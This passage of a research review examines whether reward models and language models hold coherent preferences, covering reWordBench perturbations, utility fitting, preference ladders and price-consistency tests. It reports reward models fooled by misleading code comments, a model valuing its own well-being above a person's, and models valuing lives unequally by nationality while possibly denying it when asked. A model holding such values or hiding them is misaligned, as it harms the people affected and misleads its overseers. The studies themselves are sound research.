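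A cycle in a model's preferences can be correct. The majority preferences of the three essay annotators form a cycle, so a model that predicts each one correctly will fail a transitivity test. A reward model that gives each response a single score will pass, but it must get at least one of the majorities wrong.

Some developers therefore build reward models that can represent cycles. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, give each response an ordinary score r and also a vector v, which is a list of numbers that can be pictured as an arrow. The strength of the preference for response i over response j is

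r(i) − r(j) + vᵢᵀ W vⱼ

where W is a table of numbers that makes the last term change sign when i and j swap places. In two dimensions, with arrows of length one, that term can be the sine of the angle from the first arrow to the second. If the three essay responses have equal scores and arrows 120 degrees apart, each response beats the next by 0.87, and the model predicts about a 70% chance for each of the three majority preferences. The true figure is 67%.

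This design improved accuracy on the RewardBench 2 benchmark by 1.23% with Google's small Gemma-2B-it as the base model. It did particularly well on questions with tied answers. Ties are not cycles, so these results are only weak evidence that the design detects real cycles in human preferences.

### Comparing scores across prompts

Scores on different prompts can be ranked, but the ranking may be meaningless because training on pairs compares only responses to the same prompt. If c(x) is any number that depends on the prompt x but not on the response y, the scores r(x, y) and r(x, y) + c(x) give identical predictions for every such comparison and have the same training loss. A developer could add 100 to every score on cooking questions and subtract 100 from every score on legal ones without changing that loss.

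A check for this problem compares responses to different prompts by the same standard of quality. In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) collected 948 responses from real conversations, each labeled by whether the user's feedback was positive or negative. They measured how often a reward model scored a well-received response above a badly received one when the two answered different prompts. Reward models trained on pairs did significantly worse than the WILDREWARD model, which they trained on 186,000 conversations with user satisfaction graded on a four-point scale.

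Peng and colleagues' model had an advantage, because its training data and the test came from the same collection of chats and were labelled automatically in similar ways. The result is still in the direction one would expect from the formula. It also isn't explained by the model being better overall, since the largest version scored 86.0% on the standard benchmark RewardBench, where the best model trained on pairs scored 95.1%.

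If a reward model fails this check, its scores on different prompts can't be used to infer its priorities. A score of 3 for a kind answer to one question and 2 for an honest answer to another does not show that the model values kindness more. Passing would make the two scores comparable but would not show what they measure. In this test they would measure how pleased users were, and users can be pleased with a wrong answer.

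### The same content in different words

The next check keeps the meaning fixed and changes the wording. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) created *reWordBench* by altering RewardBench, which has a better and a worse response for each prompt, in 28 ways. Some changes were trivial, such as adding quotation marks. Others imitated typing errors, paraphrased the text or targeted a particular subject such as programming. They applied most changes to both responses, so any loss of style would affect both equally and the better response should still score higher.

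They tested ten leading reward models of the time, including three that compare responses directly. The table gives results for one of the scoring models, an 8-billion-parameter model from Skywork. Guessing would get 50%.

| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Ten quotation marks on each side of the text | 91% | 92% |
| Spaces around punctuation | 92% | 91% |
| Paraphrase by another language model | 91% | 75% |
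| Letters replaced by near-identical ones from other alphabets | 90% | 59% |
| Answer formats swapped in mathematics problems | 95% | 73% |
| "# bad" after each line of the correct code and "# good" after each line of the wrong code | 93% | 22% |

An accuracy of 22% is far below chance, so the comments were reversing the model's choices. A programmer might object that a comment reading "bad" is information, even though it doesn't affect what the code does. The paraphrases are a fairer test, but a language model wrote them and Wu and colleagues checked only a small sample by hand, so some of the 16-point loss may come from paraphrases that changed the meaning. The replaced letters are the cleanest test because a human reader would see no difference.

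These figures understate the inconsistency, because they count only the net loss of accuracy. A fall from 91% to 75% means that at least 16% of the rankings flipped, and more did if some flipped from wrong to right. One model's accuracy rose from 71% to 83% when Wu and colleagues added meaningless phrases such as "and true is true" to the prompts and responses. That rise is still a coherence failure, because meaningless phrases should not change the rankings. Wu and colleagues also found large changes in scores where the ranking held. Those changes are harder to interpret when the prompt also changed, because scores on two prompts may differ by an arbitrary amount. That difference would not explain a flipped ranking, since it applies equally to both responses to a prompt.

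To reduce the problem, Wu and colleagues trained a reward model on human quality ratings together with paraphrases of the responses. If s is the human rating and y′ is a paraphrase of response y, the penalty is

(r(x, y) − s)² + α · (r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²

Wu and colleagues trained their reward model with a two-part loss. The first part penalises scores that differ from the rating, and the second penalises giving the paraphrase a different score, with a weight α that they set to 10. The average drop in accuracy across the changes fell from 15.3 points to 7.9 on ordinary chat questions and from 20.7 to 15.8 on reasoning questions. The training also helped with kinds of changes not used in training. When they used the model to select responses or train on them, a language-model judge preferred the results to those from a standard reward model in up to 59% of cases.

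However, accuracy on the unaltered questions fell from 93.6% to 90.5% for chat and from 84.6% to 78.9% for safety. Accuracy on the altered safety questions was also slightly lower than the standard model's, at 73.1% against 75.3%.

The second part of the penalty contains no information about which responses are good. Suppose a reward model gives every paraphrase the same score as the original, and someone reverses the sign of all its scores. The new model ranks every pair in the opposite order, putting threats above help and errors above correct answers, but it still scores paraphrases identically. So a model can pass the rewording check with a set of values or with their exact opposite, and only the human ratings in the first part of the penalty distinguish the two.

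Swapping the answer formats reveals something about what the scores track. In RewardBench's mathematics problems, the correct answer always appears in a box and the wrong one always follows the heading "# Answer", so a model that favours correct answers would make the same choices as one that favours boxes. Wu and colleagues exchanged the formats so that the two models would make opposite choices. The Skywork model was still 73% accurate, which suggests that both correctness and the box influence its scores. The result is informative because they knew of a rival explanation and separated the two features. Researchers also use this idea when they make deliberate edits to find what causes a high score.

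### A question and its opposite

A tester can also keep the response fixed and reverse the question. If "love" is an excellent answer to a question about the best thing ever, one might expect it to be a terrible answer to a question about the worst. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* tested this on ten reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. The researchers scored every token (a word or piece of a word) in each model's vocabulary as a complete response, which meant about 128,000 responses for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma.

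Ten reward models scored one-word answers to prompts asking for the greatest, the best and the worst thing ever. Scores for "greatest" and "best" were highly correlated in all ten, so the models did well on this simple rewording. Scores for "best" and "worst" were not simply reversed. Many tokens scored badly on both questions, and a few scored well on both, including "depends", "impossible" and "sonder", a recently invented word for the realisation that every stranger has a life as vivid as one's own.

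This may be coherent. A fragment of computer code is a bad answer to either question, and "depends" is a tolerable answer to both. Expecting the scores for the two questions to mirror each other assumes that the score measures how good the named thing is, but the training data compare how good the answers are. The result is evidence against the score measuring the named thing, but a model that scores answers could produce the same result and be entirely consistent.

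A search for the lowest-scoring short responses in one Gemma-based reward model turned up "Jews" in responses to both the "greatest" and the "worst" question. Low scores on both questions fit better with a model that penalises any mention of the group than with one that encodes contempt for it, which should have scored the word well as an answer to "worst". The researchers suggest that the penalty arises because identity groups appear disproportionately often in the unsafe or rejected responses in training data. They consider the penalty harmful in itself, since it could erase such groups from a language model's answers. The evidence is only suggestive because the search covered a few strings of tokens in one model.

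Agreement between the "best" and "greatest" questions, in contrast, did not show which values a model had. Two of the ten models came from the same developer, but one gave its highest scores to words such as "love", "wonder" and "hope", while the other ranked "freedom" first and also scored "opportunity" and "discovery" highly. When the researchers scored several thousand things, people and concepts as answers to a similar question, "Unconditional love" ranked first in five models, "Sports bra" in another, and the book "Gödel, Escher, Bach" in another. All of these models have perfectly transitive scores. Christian and colleagues later traced some differences between reward models to the language models they were built from.

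### Changes that should not matter

A related check changes a feature the tester considers irrelevant, such as length, and keeps the rest of the response the same. *RRM* (2024) points out that if the longer response wins in 80% of a dataset's comparisons, a reward model could reach 80% accuracy by counting tokens. The paper also proves that standard training can't always distinguish cases where length affects people's preferences from cases where it is only correlated with them.

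Padding a response with empty sentences would test whether a reward model scores longer responses higher. If the score rises, it depends on length or on something else that padding adds. If the score stays the same, that form of padding doesn't raise it, which rules out one interpretation of the score but leaves many others, including thoroughness, politeness and formatting.

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* also found that more common English words tended to score higher, even after controlling for how positive or negative they were. The effect was statistically significant in eight of the ten models for the "worst" question, five for "greatest" and two for "best". This evidence is only correlational, because it is hardly possible to change a word's frequency while keeping everything else about it the same. Common words may be more natural as one-word answers,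 in which case favouring them would be sensible.

Length raises the same difficulty. When GPT-4o's choices differed from the annotators' in Jahan and colleagues' tests, it chose the longer answer in 248 cases and the shorter one in 171. It may have favored length itself, or it may have given detail more weight than the annotators did. Only a preference for length itself would be a mistake based on an irrelevant feature.

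### Taking the question away

The last check removes the question and keeps the response the same. Here the score *should* change, because whether an answer is right depends on the question. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, ran this test on four models that score solutions to mathematics problems. Unlike most reward models in this field, these models estimate the probability that a solution is correct, and they learn from right-or-wrong labels instead of human comparisons. Their scores therefore have the same meaning on every prompt, so scores with and without the question can be meaningfully compared.

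For each problem, Xu and colleagues generated 32 solutions and measured how much various changes to the input moved the reward models' scores. Deleting the question moved the scores least, while deleting the reasoning and leaving only the final answer moved them most among the deletions. They also had the reward models pick the best of several solutions and measured how often the pick was correct, averaged over four sets of problems.

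| What the scoring model saw | Skywork scorer, best of 16 | Llama scorer, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| No scorer used | 64.4% | 24.8% |
| Question and solution | 66.5% | 35.2% |
| Solution only | 66.1% | 32.2% |
| Solution with the wrong question | 65.4% | 24.0% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the models check whether a solution is internally consistent, and that researchers have overstated how well the models understand the question. The first conclusion is plausible, but the second goes beyond the evidence. A model that ignored the question would do equally well with the right question, the wrong one, or none. Removing the question reduced the Llama scorer's 10.4-point gain by 3 points, more than a quarter, and giving it the wrong question eliminated the gain.

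A simpler explanation for why the missing question mattered so little is that a full solution often restates the problem, as in "the triangle has a right angle at C, so the remaining angle is 76 degrees". A reader could therefore spot many errors without seeing the original question. All the candidate solutions also answered the same question, so their internal faults could be enough to rank them.

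Xu and colleagues also replaced the numbers in the questions with random ones, which changed the scores more than deleting the question did. They treat this as further evidence that the models score solutions for consistency. But a model that scored correctness well should also change its score, because new numbers usually make the old solution wrong.

If a model's scores had depended heavily on the question, this would have shown that the model doesn't judge solutions in isolation, but not that it favours correct ones. A scorer that rewarded plausible mistakes would also need to use the question to distinguish mistakes from correct solutions.

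## Do a language model's own choices fit a single set of preferences?

A language model's choices between outcomes roughly, but not exactly, fit a single set of preferences. Unlike a reward model's scores, these choices can form a cycle because the model answers each question separately. Large models rarely produce cycles, and a single utility function predicts most of their choices. Stricter tests still reveal contradictions, some of which persist no matter how often researchers repeat the questions.

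A contradiction between a model's choices may be noise around one stable set of preferences. It may also come from a poor test, such as one that treats two different questions as the same. Or the model may switch between several orderings of the outcomes, each consistent. An average over many answers describes the model well if the contradictions are noise, but badly if the model is switching between orderings.

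### Choices within a budget

The first tests of this kind gave language models a budget and a list of prices. GPT-3.5 scored nearly perfectly on them, but its score looks less impressive because the results of such tests vary with the prompt, the model, the version and the subject, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026).

The survey also describes a difficulty in applying revealed-preference theory to language models. The theory concerns one agent choosing from explicit budgets, so a tester has to treat the prompt as the budget and the generated text as the purchase. This makes it harder to tell when two prompts pose the same problem.

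Mazeika and colleagues object that these tests covered only a few narrow choices. A model that divides its money sensibly between apples and pears may still have no stable preference between owning a kayak and preventing a recession.

### One utility function for 500 outcomes

Mazeika and colleagues looked for such views using 500 outcomes, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth. They tested 18 open-weight and 5 proprietary models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since replaced. In most experiments they asked each question ten times and showed each pair in both orders, so that a habit of answering "A" would cancel out. The outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so they asked about only some. After each round, a program chose new pairs of outcomes that had similar estimated utilities and had appeared in few comparisons.

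They then fitted a formula named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It gives each outcome a mean utility μ and a spread σ. On each question, the model behaves as if it drew a utility for each outcome from a bell curve with that mean and spread, and picked the outcome with the higher draw:

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Φ turns the result into a probability, with Φ(0) equal to 50%. If a horse has a mean of 1, a kayak has a mean of 0, and both have a spread of 0.5, the model picks the horse about 92% of the time. If the horse's spread were 2, with the means unchanged, the model would pick it only 69% of the time.

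When this formula fits well, a single ordering of the outcomes, plus some noise, accounts for the choices. The fitted utilities predicted held-out choices more accurately in larger models. Cycles also became rarer with size, falling below 1% of sampled triples in the largest models. Random choices would produce cycles in a quarter of triples.

A ranking gives only the order of a model's preferences, so Mazeika and colleagues used gambles to test the sizes of its utilities. If $100 has a utility of 2 and $0 has a utility of 0, an even chance of either should have a utility of 1. They compared the utility implied by a model's choices about each gamble with the probability-weighted average of its prizes' utilities, and the gap was smaller for larger models. The same trend held when the models had to supply the probabilities. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the US presidency in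 2028 was close to the average utility of the individual candidates winning, weighted by their chances.

Two further results suggest that the utilities are more than a summary of "A" and "B" answers. The researchers trained probes, which are simple linear formulas, to predict each outcome's utility from a model's internal activations. In the larger models, these predictions accounted for choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. The activations therefore contain the information, but the model may not use it to choose. The researchers also asked the models open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum. The largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. A later section discusses whether such preferences affect behaviour more widely.

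The best-known results concern what the utilities favour. To compare amounts of different goods, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve for N units of each good:

U(N) = a · ln(N) + b

They then calculated how many units of one good had the same utility as a given number of another. By this method, GPT-4o would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, and it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. It may deny valuing one country's people above another's when asked directly.

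These exchange rates are sensitive to the shape of the curve. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate between them is the exponential of the difference in b divided by a. A difference of 0.5 gives a rate of about 1.65 when a is 1, but about 12 when a is 0.2. A high rate could therefore mean that a model strongly favours one country, or that it leans slightly towards one and barely distinguishes saving ten people from saving a hundred.

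When GPT-4o chose between $1,000 now and other sums later, its choices fitted a hyperbolic curve, in which a delay of n months divides the value of money by 1 + kn. The curve implies a familiar inconsistency, in which preferences reverse as time passes, though the experiment did not test for this. With k at 0.1, a chooser would take $1,000 now over $1,500 in six months, but would prefer $1,500 in 30 months to $1,000 in 24 months. After two years, the second choice becomes the same as the first, and the chooser would want to switch to the $1,000.

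Mazeika and colleagues treat the remaining contradictions as noise around a single ordering. Their results support this for broad differences between outcomes. But they tested the fit on new pairings of the same 500 outcomes, so the test does not show whether the ordering extends to other outcomes.

### Making one option steadily better

*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) cites the familiar argument from decision theory that it is easy to fit a utility function to a fixed set of choices. The paper tests whether a model's choices fit a single set of preferences by changing the outcomes in small steps. If a model prefers an ordinary generator to a kayak, and an excellent generator to an ordinary one, it should also prefer the excellent generator to the kayak.

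The researchers took outcomes from the previous study and had Claude Opus 4.6 write a seven-step "ladder" for each, with the original statement in the middle, three worse versions below it and three better ones above. Human reviewers picked out 35 ladders for revision. GPT-5.5 then audited all 146, and the researchers kept 100. They dropped a ladder if GPT-5.5's judgments often contradicted the intended order, if the model could not sort the seven steps exactly, or if it found strong evidence that the steps changed something besides the intended property.

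Each model compared every step with 30 fixed statements, 20 times per pair, with each option first in half of the trials. Each ladder paired with one statement gives a curve of seven win rates, for a total of 3,000 curves per model. A curve passes if the win rate never falls from one step to the next, a standard called strict monotonicity. For example, win rates of 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 65%, 75% and 90% pass, but the curve would fail if the fifth were 45%, because that is lower than the fourth.

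Across 16 configurations (models with reasoning switched on or off), an average of 59.5% of curves passed, whereas a perfectly consistent model would pass every time. Seven different win rates in random order would pass only once in 5,040 times, so the models were clearly responding to the steps.

The scores ranged from 10.1% to 80.1%. The lowest score deserves little weight. It belongs to GLM-4.5 Base, a model without the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The researchers calculated its preferences from the probabilities it assigned to the answers, but they counted the other models' actual answers. Exact ties count as passes, and they are much more common in counts than in continuous probabilities. An appendix also describes this model's trend as running in the wrong direction, which is hard to reconcile with the significant upward trend reported for 87.4% of its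 curves. Without this model, the average is 62.8%.

#### Whose order is it?

When the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they chose the higher one 97.3% of the time on average. Ajayi and colleagues use this result to answer the objection that the ladders impose their designers' values, and that a model that fails may simply disagree about which step is better. Because the models almost always chose the same order themselves, the contradiction is between a model's own answers.

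The figures for GPT-5.4 without reasoning support this. It chose the higher step 99.0% of the time, but only 41.3% of its curves passed. Each failed curve contains at least one fall, so the win rate must have fallen across at least 9.8% of all pairs of neighbouring steps. Even if all its errors within ladders involved neighbouring steps, it would have misjudged only about 3.5% of those pairs.

The audit was less decisive about whether each step changed only one property. Only 9 of the 146 ladders passed that test outright, and the researchers kept the 115 with inconclusive results if they passed the other tests. This is a limited problem because transitivity applies to any three options, however they differ. Choosing the kayak over the excellent generator would still be a contradiction if the better generator were also quieter.

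#### How much does a small dip matter?

The pass mark is also strict, because one small dip fails a curve that otherwise rises all the way. Ajayi and colleagues therefore report more lenient measures. The closest curve without a change of direction accounted for 93% of the variation in win rates on average, and a statistical test found a significant upward trend in 77.2% of curves. They also used a statement's position on its ladder to predict choices they had held back, and position improved the predictions significantly for 95.1% of the combinations of ladder and model.

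They conclude that the models respond to the valued property but do not preserve its full order. The less strict measures also support part of the objection, since they show that most failures are local departures from a rising curve. If the win rate passed or failed each of the six steps independently, an overall pass rate of 59.5% would require it to pass each step about 92% of the time.

The contradictions may also involve options between which a model has little preference. Ajayi and colleagues ran the trials at temperature 0, which makes a model give its most probable answer nearly every time. A model that leans 51% to 49% towards the kayak will then choose it in nearly every repetition, and a model with a preferential gap between the two options would also repeat one choice. The win rates near 0% or 100%, which Ajayi and colleagues stress as a sign that the models answered decisively,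 could therefore come from weak preferences or none. The paper also accepts that some neighbouring steps may be too similar for a model to tell apart.

The ladders show that a model's rough ordering extends to new outcomes, but its exact ordering often does not. At temperature 0, random variation between repeated answers probably doesn't explain the results, and neither does a dispute over values. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the model may respond differently to the wording of each pairing, which would be more likely to change its answer when the two outcomes are nearly tied.

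#### Reasoning, size and topic

Six models were tested with and without reasoning. The table gives the share of curves that passed the test and the share with a significant upward trend.

| Model | Passed, no reasoning | Passed, reasoning | Upward trend, no reasoning | Upward trend, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
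| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

Reasoning raised the pass rate in five models, most in the smallest GPT-5.4, and lowered it in GLM-4.5 Hybrid. It also made upward trends less common in all six. Some of the gain in pass rate may therefore come from flatter curves, since a flat curve passes. If a model prefers every version of a generator to some minor inconvenience, its win rate is 100% at every step. Those choices are consistent, but they don't show whether the model can put the steps in the right order. With reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 passed on 80.1% of curves and had an upward trend on 58.0%, so at least 22% of its curves passed without a significant upward trend.

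Unlike Mazeika and colleagues, Ajayi and colleagues did not find that larger models were more consistent. The mid-sized GPT-5.4 Mini beat the full GPT-5.4 with and without reasoning, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters passed 60.0% of the time. Developers often train small models on the outputs of large ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate. Ajayi and colleagues speculate that this training may make the small models more consistent.

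Results also varied by topic. Without reasoning, the average pass rate was 38% for personal freedom and 68% for life and species. With reasoning, the figures were 39% and 89%. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce real disagreement in their training text on contested subjects such as freedom and religion. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is limited because only three of the ladders concerned personal freedom, four life and species, and one religion.

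### Several orderings in one model

A model trained on text from people who disagree might reproduce different people's rankings on different occasions. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested this idea on seven open-weight models in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. The models judged which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two US cities had more people, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items, and the models compared every pair in both orders and under four wordings of the question, with random letters labelling the options.

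Chawla and colleagues first tested whether a single noisy ordering could explain the answers, using a rule called strong stochastic transitivity. If a model picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, it must pick A over C at least as often as the higher of those two rates. With rates of 70% and 80%, it must pick A over C at least 80% of the time. A rate of 75% would break the rule by 5 points, even though there is no cycle.

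Chawla and colleagues measured the average shortfall across all triples of items. To estimate how much shortfall would appear by chance, they ranked the items by average win rate and fitted a curve linking the gap between two items' averages to the probability that one beats the other. The curve could have any shape as long as a larger gap never made a win less likely. They then simulated 1,000 sets of answers from the curve.

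The models' real shortfalls were larger than the simulated ones in nearly every case. This was also true when the researchers analysed each wording and each order separately, so averaging over prompts was not the cause. In these separate analyses, the typical excess was about 9 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on the car dilemmas but only 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations.

The paper concludes that no single ordering can explain the choices, but this holds only if every item is equally noisy. The Thurstone formula that Mazeika and colleagues used allows a different spread for each outcome, so choices based on a single ordering can still break the rule. For example, suppose three outcomes have means of 2, 1 and 0, and spreads of 0.5, 0.5 and 2. The formula gives 92% for the first over the second, 69% for the second over the third, and 83% for the first over the third. Under the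 rule, the last figure should be at least 92%.

A cycle in a model's majority choices is stronger evidence, because the Thurstone formula cannot produce one, whatever the spreads. For example, Chawla and colleagues report that GPT-OSS 20B usually chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

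#### Counting the orderings

To explain such cases, the researchers fitted a mixture of Bradley–Terry models. On each question, the language model behaves as if it first picked one of up to five orderings, with fixed probabilities, and then answered from that ordering's scores. The formula also allows for some answers being coin flips:

P(i preferred to j) = Σ πₖ · [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) · σ(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ)]

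Here πₖ is the probability of using ordering k, αₖ is the share of choices made by coin flip, θᵢₖ is item i's score in ordering k, and σ is the Bradley–Terry curve. A model that used each of the three essay annotators' rankings a third of the time would reproduce their cycle in its answers.

The researchers report an effective number of orderings, which gives less weight to rare ones. Two equally common orderings count as 2. Human answers to the car dilemmas split into orderings with weights of 59%, 26% and 15%, for an effective number of 2.57. In the table, an asterisk marks a fit that did not settle reliably.

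| Model | Car dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97* |

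The mixture usually predicted choices about held-back pairs at least as well as a single ordering did, with the largest gains on the car dilemmas and half-lives. This supports the explanation, but the counts of orderings are less certain near the top of the range, because five was the maximum and the method recovered five orderings poorly in tests on artificial data.

The mixture also leaves some contradictions unexplained. Eight of the 28 combinations in the table have an effective count of 1.00, yet all eight failed the test for a single ordering. OLMo 3 7B's answers about half-lives had one of the largest shortfalls. One possible reason is that a mixture can't produce a decisive cycle. Any consistent ordering can match at most two of the three preferences in a cycle, so the three rates in a mixture can't add up to more than 200%. If a model picks A over B, B over C and C over A 80% of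 the time each, the rates add up to 240%, and no mixture of consistent orderings will fit. Chawla and colleagues note that contradictions can also arise if a model compares different pairs on different qualities, such as age in one case and profession in another, or if its errors on related pairs are linked. Their method cannot distinguish linked errors from multiple orderings.

Switching between orderings also explains the ladder results poorly. If every ordering puts the excellent generator above the ordinary one, any mixture of them must choose the excellent generator over the kayak at least as often as it chooses the ordinary generator over the kayak. The explanation would work only if some orderings ranked the ordinary generator above the excellent one, which is hard to believe because the ladder's steps were chosen to be plainly better or worse.

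Even when several orderings fit well, they may not represent different sets of values. On the car dilemmas, the most common human ordering protected children and pregnant women, and the next protected doctors and executives. These look like different moral views. But DeepSeek-R1 14B also had about three orderings of cities by population, even though that question has a correct answer. Two ranked Denver third among the 50 cities, while the most common ranked it 41st. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion. A model could be similarly confused about a moral question, so we can't infer how many sets of values it has from the number of orderings.

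### Prices that do not add up

Asking for amounts of money makes the test stricter, because the answers have to agree in size as well as direction. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a short description of a traveller or renter, such as someone who wants to keep the fare low, and asked them to estimate what that person would pay. The test therefore measures how consistently a model estimates someone else's preferences. Many systems now use such estimates to make recommendations.

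In some questions, the researchers asked for the most the person would pay for a flight, apartment or hotel room. In others, they described two offers with prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the offers equally attractive.

Suppose a model estimates that someone would pay up to $400 for flight X and $300 for flight Y. If X costs $350 and Y costs $200, X leaves the person $50 better off and Y leaves them $100 better off. The model should therefore estimate that Y's price could rise by $50 before the two flights became equally attractive. If it instead estimates that Y must become $20 cheaper to be as attractive as X, the first method recommends Y and the second recommends X.

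For each model and description, Ford and colleagues looked for the set of dollar values that best matched the average answers. The values could depend in any way on features such as travel time or airline. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.5, GPT-OSS 120B and Llama 3.3 70B failed in all nine combinations of subject and description, and Qwen 3.6 27B failed in four. Qwen's lower count doesn't mean that it was more consistent. Its average error on flights was the largest of the six, so its answers probably varied more from one call to the next, which makes a contradiction harder to confirm.

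The typical error was 1.6% to 6.1% of the listed price for flights and apartments, and 18.9% to 44.9% for hotels. Depending on the model, answers to the two kinds of question differed significantly in 41.7% to 87.5% of the 48 comparisons, and clearly favoured opposite offers in 2.1% to 12.5%.

Models' answers were also inconsistent across questions of the same kind. The change in price between two offers should equal the sum of the changes along a chain of offers between them. Ford and colleagues took four pairs of offers that differed in one feature, such as floor area, and divided the difference into steps. For GPT-OSS 120B, the average error was 8.3% of the price with two steps and 36.2% with sixteen. Small biases in each answer may accumulate, but four pairs are too few to establish a general pattern.

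Noise can't explain these results, because the researchers asked each question 15 times, compared the averages, and allowed for the remaining random variation. A more serious possibility is that the test is flawed, because it assumes that an extra dollar matters equally at every price, which isn't true for someone with a fixed budget. Hotel prices ran from $100 to $1,000 a night, and someone looking for good value might not be able to pay $1,000. The hotel questions also had a different design, so their larger errors do not prove that hotels are harder to value consistently.

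People may be no more consistent than the model. Survey researchers know that people's stated willingness to pay depends on how the question is asked, but the experiment included no human answers for comparison. The results show that no single utility function of this kind fits the average answers, but they don't show which answer, if either, matches what the person wants.

### What averaging hides

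Averaging a model's answers across option orders and wordings can hide the reasons for its choices. If the model picks X over Y half the time, it may be indifferent and choose at random, it may always choose whichever option comes first, or it may always choose X under one wording and Y under another.

Mazeika and colleagues argue, with good evidence, that a model that picks the same letter when the options are swapped is usually indifferent between them. GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car. When they raised the sum to $10,000, it took the money in both orders, and when they lowered it to $1,000, it took the car in both. So it had a clear preference except when the options were close in value. Across many models, counting same-letter answers as a 50% preference for each option also made the fitted utilities better at predicting other choices.

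Mazeika and colleagues translated their preference questions into other languages, rephrased them, relabelled the options and placed the questions after long passages of software code. GPT-4o's utilities stayed highly correlated across these changes. But a correlation over hundreds of outcomes depends mostly on large differences in utility, such as that between an asteroid impact and a free kayak. Many pairs of outcomes with similar utilities could switch order without lowering the correlation much.

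A model's choices can also depend on how many options it is given. Jotautaitė, Phuong and colleagues (2025), in *From Stability to Inconsistency*, used GPT-4o to help write 1,079 moral dilemmas, each with up to six possible actions based on values such as care, fairness and loyalty. They presented the actions one at a time, in pairs, in threes and all together. GPT-4o rarely chose the action based on sanctity when there were alternatives, but fairly often agreed with it when it was the only one shown. Llama 3 70B often chose the action based on authority from a longer list but rejected it when it was shown alone.

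Jotautaitė and colleagues treat these shifts as inconsistency that a single format would have hidden. But some of them may be sensible. A person can approve of an action and still prefer five others, or choose the least bad option from a list and refuse it when doing nothing is allowed. It would be a clearer contradiction if the preference between two options changed when a third was added. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) proposes an index for this, based on whether the difference in utility between two options stays the same as the list grows.

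Averages can also mislead when researchers compare models. On the car dilemmas, Chawla and colleagues found that Qwen 3.6 35B and GPT-OSS 20B had similar overall rankings, although some of their underlying orderings disagreed. DeepSeek-R1 14B and GPT-OSS 20B had dissimilar overall rankings but shared some orderings. If a model does switch between orderings, its answer to a user's single question may come from an ordering that the average conceals.

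## Do coherent preferences predict what a system does elsewhere?

A language model's ranking of outcomes predicts its answers to similar questions well, but predicts much less about what it does when it isn't asked to compare outcomes. In the most direct test so far, models wrote no better when good work would supposedly lead to an outcome they ranked high than when it would lead to one they ranked low.

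### A ranking and a motive

Someone who follows football can rank fifty teams consistently by strength without caring which one wins. A model's forced choices might likewise produce a coherent ranking that doesn't reflect what the model cares about. When it picks 1,000 saved lives over one, it may only be giving the answer that its training made likely. Chawla and colleagues had models rank cities by population in much the same format, and nobody would infer from those rankings that the models favor larger cities.

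A ranking is also a motive if the system acts to bring about the outcomes it ranks higher. To test for a motive, researchers need to observe behaviour other than another answer to the original question. They should observe it in a separate conversation, because a model that has just stated a preference may stick to it to be consistent. They also can't tell the model to act on its preferences, because obedience would then explain the result. Mazeika and colleagues' open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, don't test for a motive, because naming a painting is still a way of saying which outcome is better.

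### Promising a model what it prefers

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. The experiment first collected forced choices in four domains: saving people of different religions, saving people from different countries, saving animals of different species, and enacting different policies. The Thurstone formula, fitted separately to each model and domain, predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average and at least 88.9% in every case. Utilities also rose almost perfectly with the number of people or animals saved. The preferences were coherent by these measures, and some were disturbing. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a blog post about the experiment, reports that the models valued people from sub-Saharan African countries far above people from Western European ones.

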